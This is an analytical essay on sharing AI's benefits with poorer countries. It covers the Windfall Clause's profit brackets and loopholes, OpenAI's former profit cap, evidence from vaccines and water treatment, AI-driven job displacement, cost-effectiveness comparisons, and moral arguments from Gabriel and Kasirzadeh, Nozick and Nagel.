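| Profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|---|
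| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. The company owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2,412 billion ($24.12 billion), and 20% of the remaining $2,320 billion ($464 billion). They calculate a total of $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the profit.

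At today's size of the world economy, the same brackets give much smaller sums for any company that now exists:

| Yearly profit | Calculation | Owed | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss | – | $0 | – |
| $100 billion | Below the first threshold | $0 | 0% |
| $260 billion, about Nvidia's current rate | 1% of $140 billion | $1.4 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 trillion | 1% of $880 billion | $8.8 billion | 0.9% |
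| $3 trillion | 1% of $1,080 billion, plus 20% of $1,800 billion | $371 billion | 12% |

If Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, had signed and the clause covered chipmakers, it would owe just under half of the UN fund's target each year. A developer that loses money would owe nothing, however valuable its shares. This is a gap, because a developer can spend all its income on computing power for the next model and report losses for years while its founders and investors become very rich. O'Keefe and colleagues include small payments on profits below 1% of world output to show that signatories mean to comply and to test the system before the large sums arrive.

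O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American directors could legally promise to give away billions, even though they have to act in their company's interest, because courts allow directors wide discretion over donations and judge a decision by what it could be expected to cost at the time. The paper compares the clause to stock options, such as those Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. These were reasonable pay when the company was worth about $100 million, though they later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax.

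They also estimated that signing in 2019 would have an expected cost of $649 million, assuming a 1% chance of owing $488 billion every year from 2060 and discounting later payments by 10% a year. Those assumptions seem to imply a higher cost, about $1.1 billion, but a large company could afford either. Gilead, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash.

That argument is harder to make now. If a company sees a 10% chance of the same yearly payments starting in ten years, the expected cost of signing is about $200 billion, and its directors could no longer defend it as a cheap gesture. Signing has therefore become most expensive for the companies most likely to earn a windfall.

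Many people would rather tax such profits and let elected governments spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, and would let the clause reduce what a company owes if the combined burden of the clause and taxes became too heavy. They favor the clause because it needs only a company's agreement rather than a political majority, and because it could send money abroad. The ability to send money abroad matters most for poorer countries, because tax on an American company's profit goes mainly to the American government. But the clause does not guarantee poorer countries a share. Its stated purposes include supporting workers who lose their jobs to AI, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money.

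Companies could also avoid much of the payment by splitting up, because the rate jumps from 1% to 20% on earnings above 1% of world output. A company that earned $2.4 trillion would owe about $251 billion, while two companies that earned $1.2 trillion each would owe about $22 billion in total. A well-drafted contract could count related companies together, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that it could not prevent all evasion.

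No large AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, but OpenAI once had something similar. From 2019 it capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. OpenAI dropped the cap in its 2025 reorganisation and instead gave the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, ordinary shares and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The foundation can use its shares today, whereas the cap might never have paid it anything. But it gave up its claim to everything above the cap, which would have been worth most if OpenAI made extremely large profits, the situation the Windfall Clause was written for.

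## The argument from the old technologies to AI, premise by premise

People who call for benefit sharing often compare AI with vaccines or electricity. Written out in full, the argument behind the comparison has five premises:

1. Specific failures, and not only low incomes, kept clean water, vaccines and electricity from poor people.
2. Deliberate action made those technologies spread sooner or more deeply.
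3. Advanced AI shares the features that caused the failures.
4. The benefits of sharing AI justify the cost, compared with other uses of the money.
5. Those who are able to act have reason to.

The conclusion that they should act now follows only if all five premises hold for the same use of AI. Software that finds tuberculosis on X-rays may closely resemble a vaccine, while an assistant for writing computer code hardly does. If a premise fails for some uses, the conclusion doesn't follow for those uses but may still hold for others.

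### How much poverty explains

Poor countries may have lacked taps, vaccines and power lines simply because they were poor, and got them as they grew richer. Income clearly matters a lot. Most households without electricity could not pay for even a basic service, and sewers are rare in low-income countries. In *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996), the economists Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated that when a country's income rises by 10%, its infant mortality eventually falls by 2–4%. By that estimate, doubling income would eventually cut infant mortality by 13–24%.

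However, the demographer Samuel Preston estimated in 1975 that rising incomes accounted for only 10–25% of the earlier gain in life expectancy between the 1930s and the 1960s. He showed that people in the 1960s lived much longer than people with the same real income had in the 1930s. He credited most of the rest of the gain to things that did not depend on a country's own income, such as vaccines and insecticides developed elsewhere.

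Childhood vaccination still fits Preston's account. Coverage in Gavi-supported countries is close to the world average, and Rwanda's is much higher than Nigeria's, although Nigeria is richer. Income explains more about access to sewers, because they cost much more per person. Failures other than poverty therefore seem to explain the most about who gets a technology when it is cheap per user, as an AI service that runs on a basic phone can be.

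If income matters most, AI's effect on economic growth could matter more to poor people than any service it provides. *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026), by the research group Rethink Priorities, sorts the obstacles to growth into geography (such as disease, heat and poor soils), bad institutions, and trade. The group expects AI to help most with geography, through better diagnosis, crop breeding and weather forecasts, but doubts that geography is the main obstacle in many poorer countries. It cites M-Pesa, a mobile money service in East Africa, as a warning, because M-Pesa reduced poverty but the evidence that it raised productivity across the economy is much weaker.

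### What would have happened anyway

Deliberate action deserves credit only if a technology would otherwise have spread more slowly. This is hardly in doubt for smallpox, because no country could have ended the disease worldwide by growing richer. Gavi's effect is harder to establish.

In *Regression discontinuity analysis of Gavi's impact on vaccination rates* (2019), Sarah Dykstra and three other economists compared countries just below Gavi's original eligibility limit, an income of $1,000 per person, with similar countries just above it. They found that the aid did not raise coverage of cheap existing vaccines, because it displaced other spending on immunisation. They found large gains for some newer, more expensive vaccines, against Hib and rotavirus, though the statistical evidence for these was weaker. The comparison provides little evidence about the poorest countries, whose incomes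 were far below the limit.

A donor who pays for AI faces the same problem. Paying for a basic chatbot in India, where OpenAI has offered a free year's subscription, would mostly save money for the company or its customers. Paying for X-ray software in a clinic with no radiologist and no budget is closer to buying Hib vaccine in 2000.

### Whether markets make benefit sharing redundant

Unlike a vaccine or a sewer, AI travels over phones and cables that people have already paid for, and a company can improve its model for users in many countries on the same day. People in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times, which Dennis and colleagues cite in support of the objection that benefit sharing is redundant.

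On the other side, they report that a month's moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model when they wrote, cost about $18 through the API, or 9% of monthly GDP per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. But the price of answers of a given quality fell 99% from 2022 to 2024, and a similar fall would bring the Ethiopian figure below 0.2%. People on low incomes can therefore soon afford the previous year's models, though they may never be able to afford the newest ones.

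The World Bank projected AI use by assuming it would grow along the same kind of curve as internet use. Use in poorer countries would rise more than tenfold in a decade, but the gap with high-income countries would still widen, from 24 percentage points to 46 by 2035. The projection also assumes that 95% of people in high-income countries and 75% elsewhere will use AI by 2055, so part of the lasting gap comes from that assumption. Even so, it shows how markets could eventually reach most people and still leave poorer countries behind for a generation.

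Katya Klinova, who heads work on AI for development at the UN Secretary-General's innovation lab, observes that smartphones are now common even in villages where houses have dirt floors and no sanitation. Markets brought the phones, because each buyer gets most of the benefit, but did not bring sewers. She expects the same split among uses of AI. Even a system that could discover any drug might not be used against diseases that mainly affect poor people, since drug companies have long found those diseases unprofitable.

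She also doubts that today's language models will do much for market traders and other informal workers, whose low productivity holds many poorer countries back. These workers might need AI with different abilities, which companies serving richer customers have little reason to develop, so the redundancy objection is a weak argument against paying for such tools.

### Jobs that AI could take

Vaccinating people in Boston doesn't make people in Dhaka poorer, but using AI in Boston can, if it does work that people in Dhaka now sell. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, explain how this could leave a whole country worse off. Poorer countries tend to export what they have in abundance, usually cheap labour or natural resources. If AI lets rich countries make the same goods with less of either, the price of those exports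 falls, and the exporting countries can afford fewer imports.

One of their models describes a world that makes all its goods from skilled labour and natural resources:

output = (skilled labour)^γ × (natural resources)^(1 − γ)

In competitive markets, the owners of natural resources then earn a share 1 − γ of world output. Suppose world output is 100 and that share is 20%, so resource exporters earn 20. If AI raises output to 150 but cuts their share to 10%, they earn 15, which is 25% less than before even though the world is 50% richer. Chile suffered a loss of this kind between the world wars, when synthetic fertiliser ruined its nitrate exports.

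A new technology's effect on wages depends on whether it makes employers want more or fewer workers at the old wage. Because total output has grown, a government can tax the winners within its country and compensate the losers, but Korinek and Stiglitz stress that no institution can do this across borders. Their models are theoretical and predate ChatGPT. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge vast uncertainty about AI's effects and think some countries, such as China, may be among the winners.

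The World Bank's 2026 estimates look better for poorer countries:

| Share of existing jobs | Low- and middle-income countries | High-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation by generative AI | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Could become meaningfully more productive with AI | 16.2% | 18.7% |

For every job at risk, AI could help 3.6 jobs in poorer countries and only 1.3 in rich ones. Dawn's *Study highlights uneven global impact of generative artificial intelligence on jobs* describes research by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank on 135 countries, which found that people in jobs AI could automate are often online already, while many of those it could help lack reliable internet. The job losses may therefore come before the gains.

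Early data on hiring show little overall effect in poorer countries but clear losses in some occupations. Across 84 economies, the World Bank found that adverts for jobs that AI can easily replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release. The fall elsewhere was small and could be due to chance. In South Asia, however, generative AI has cut monthly adverts for the most replaceable white-collar jobs by about 20%. Such jobs are few but matter for growth. In Kenya, knowledge-intensive services such as IT and finance accounted for 2% of jobs but 19% of growth between 2006 and 2019.

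The 4.5% figure also leaves out jobs that could disappear because production moves. If better robots lead a clothing company to sew in Germany, a machinist in Dhaka loses work that a chatbot could not do. Rethink Priorities considers this danger especially serious, because moving workers from farms into export factories has been the most reliable way for poor countries to catch up. This was already getting harder before AI.

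Even if AI makes every country richer, it could slow this catching up. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies and from 4.1% to 4.9% in emerging and developing ones. The poorer group's lead in growth shrinks from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3.

Poorer countries could not protect call-centre jobs by refusing AI, because their customers abroad would still automate. Giving a laid-off worker a better chatbot would do little to replace her wages. If displacement becomes serious, it will strengthen the case for sharing AI's profits more than the case for sharing access. Korinek and Stiglitz propose international tax rules that would let countries tax digital transactions within their borders.

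### Chlorine, vaccines or AI

Money spent on an AI service could usually buy something else, and some of the alternatives are extremely cost-effective. Water treatment, for example, gains a year of healthy life for $28–72. A child's death means losing about 30 years of healthy life if one gives less weight to years further in the future, as economists often do, and about 85 if one weights all years equally. Water treatment therefore saves a child's life for very roughly $800–6,000.

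AI also has strong competitors in schooling. In *How to Improve Education Outcomes Most Efficiently?* (2020), Noam Angrist and colleagues compared many programmes, using as their unit what a pupil learns in a year in one of the world's best school systems, about 0.8 standard deviations. The most cost-effective programmes delivered three such years of learning for $100.

By the same measure, pupils in the AI tutoring trial in Nigeria gained 0.39 of a year. The programme cost about $48 a pupil, or about $120 per full year gained. Pupils using the Ghanaian tutor gained 0.45 of a year, at a cost of about $5 for each extra pupil, or about $11 per full year gained. The $5 leaves out fixed costs, and pupils in both trials also got extra hours of learning. A year gained through AI tutoring could cost a third as much as one gained through the best ordinary programmes, or more than three times as much.

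Estimates of school years gained also depend heavily on which school systems are used for comparison. The World Bank converts the average gain from AI tutoring, 0.12 standard deviations, into 0.56 years of ordinary schooling in poorer countries, where pupils learn little in a year. In the best school systems, the same gain equals only 0.15 years of schooling.

| Use of the money | Estimated cost | Evidence |
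|---|---|---|
| Water treatment | $28–72 per healthy year | 18 randomised trials with data on deaths |
| Pneumococcal vaccine | $83 per healthy year | Model of deaths prevented |
| Best ordinary teaching programmes | $33 per year of good schooling | Review of many programmes |
| AI tutoring | $11–120 per year of good schooling | Two short trials |
| AI advice to clinicians in Nairobi | 4 cents per patient | One trial, with no clear gain in health |

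Nobody yet knows what it costs to gain a healthy year through AI advice to clinicians, but we can calculate how effective the Nairobi tool would have to be to match treating water with chlorine. Chlorine costs $50 per healthy year gained. The model costs 4 cents a patient, or $40 for 1,000 patients, so it would have to save 0.8 healthy years among them. Counting 30 healthy years for each death, that means preventing one child's death in about 37,000 visits. The trial had 9,347 patients, too few to detect an effect that small, so the tool could still be as cost-effective as chlorine.

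But that counts only the model. If computers, software and support came to a dollar a patient, the tool would have to prevent one death in about 1,500 visits, or three deaths in the trial's AI group. That would be a lot, since only 17 patients in the comparison group died or were hospitalized.

The value of AI that reads X-rays depends on what a clinic would otherwise do. The World Bank cites an official assessment in the Indian state of Maharashtra that found tuberculosis software cheaper and more accurate than radiologists. In Nigerian lung-health camps, where staff already asked people about symptoms, adding AI-assisted X-rays found only eight more cases and raised the cost considerably. The Bank says such analyses are rare, and calls language models for frontline health care "not yet a priority". India's monsoon forecasts remain the most promising case on projected returns.

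The right comparison also depends on who is paying. Gavi is short of money, so a dollar it spent on AI would probably come out of vaccines. An AI company with idle servers can offer free answers at little cost, although if it wanted to save the most lives, it could sell the computing time and donate the money.

### Five moral arguments for sharing

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. In their view, an opportunity to benefit is not enough, so a free chatbot does not satisfy the claim of a farmer who cannot get online.

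They begin with two inventions. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented forceps for difficult births, then kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1959 an engineer at Volvo invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the design for free. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, so the argument implies duties for his own employer.

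**Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 includes a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. People also have rights to basic health, food and education, and they have a claim to a technology when it is the only way, or the best practical way, to secure these. The duty to provide it falls first on their own government, then on others able to help. The claim ends once basic needs are met. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also accept that AI is not yet needed to secure most of these rights.

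**Wasted potential.** Many people who disagree about ethics accept that someone who can do enormous good at little cost to themselves ought to do it. The principle covers any benefit, not only basic needs. A critic can object that AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small compared with the possible gains, but they acknowledge that some philosophers think the absolute cost to the giver always matters.

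**Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody chooses where to be born, so people with better luck have a responsibility to make outcomes fairer. Critics may agree that this is unfair but deny that it creates a duty for people who did not cause it.

**Shared knowledge.** AI companies build on centuries of mathematics and science, on publicly funded research, and on the work of miners, teachers and others around the world. People who draw on a common effort owe something in return. It is hard to show that every fisher or child on a remote island has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that nobody can trace each contribution, so the best practical way to repay the contributors is to make sure that everyone benefits.

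**Unfair global rules.** Trade, investment and property rules often favour rich countries, and they shape the lives of people who had no real choice about them. Those who gain from these rules, or have the power to correct their effects, share a duty to correct them. This argument depends on disputed claims about how much harm the rules cause.

The arguments leave open how much each person should get and how. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that inventors may deserve more than others, and that ordinary sales can satisfy the claim if the price does not keep people out, but they reject an exclusive right to the benefits. The moral case therefore allows leaving basic chatbots to the market.

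### Ownership and citizenship

The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people who acquire things fairly and trade them freely are entitled to what they have, however unequal the result. In one of his examples, a researcher makes a new drug from materials anyone can get, then refuses to sell it except on his own terms. Nozick held that the researcher wrongs no one, because other people are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. Nozick also denied that people owe payment for benefits they did not ask for, which would include the knowledge they inherit. Job losses in Dhaka would not change his view, because he did not count losses from ordinary competition as a wrong.

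Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies gather public knowledge on an industrial scale, rather than receiving it passively, and sell what they make from it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also ask how one person's invention can oblige everyone else to respect an exclusive claim. Nozick's drug example fits AI poorly too, because companies trained their models on text and images that other people had made, often without asking, so it is disputed whether they acquired everything fairly. In any case, Nozick objects mainly to force, so his objection counts against a compulsory global tax on AI profits but not against a founder's pledge or a contract that a company signs freely, such as the Windfall Clause.

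The philosopher Thomas Nagel argues in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005) that people owe one another economic fairness only if they live under the same state, because it imposes laws on them and acts in their name. They owe everyone else a humanitarian minimum, such as help against starvation and easily preventable disease. On this view, Americans might owe poorer Americans a fair share of AI's gains but owe Malawians only relief from the worst deprivation. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the world economy also imposes rules on people who did not choose them. They point to theorists who hold that this creates duties of justice across borders, even if weaker ones than those among citizens.

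Nagel's minimum would still justify a good deal of benefit sharing, but it makes the cost comparison decisive. If rich countries owe poor people protection from early death, they should provide it as cheaply as they can, and for now that usually means chlorine and vaccines before AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh would say that the money for better alternatives often does not come. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income in 2023. A company that controls a useful technology may then have a duty to share it, even if cash from someone else would do more good.

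### Why now?

Even if all of this is right, waiting may be better. A donor who waits two years will probably pay far less for the same answers and will know more about which services work.

But waiting does not make rural power lines much cheaper, digitize clinic records or produce speech recordings in small languages. This work takes years and will be useful whichever AI model comes next. Trials also take time, and until someone pays for them, a health minister choosing between chlorine and an AI nurse line will have cost-effectiveness figures only for chlorine.
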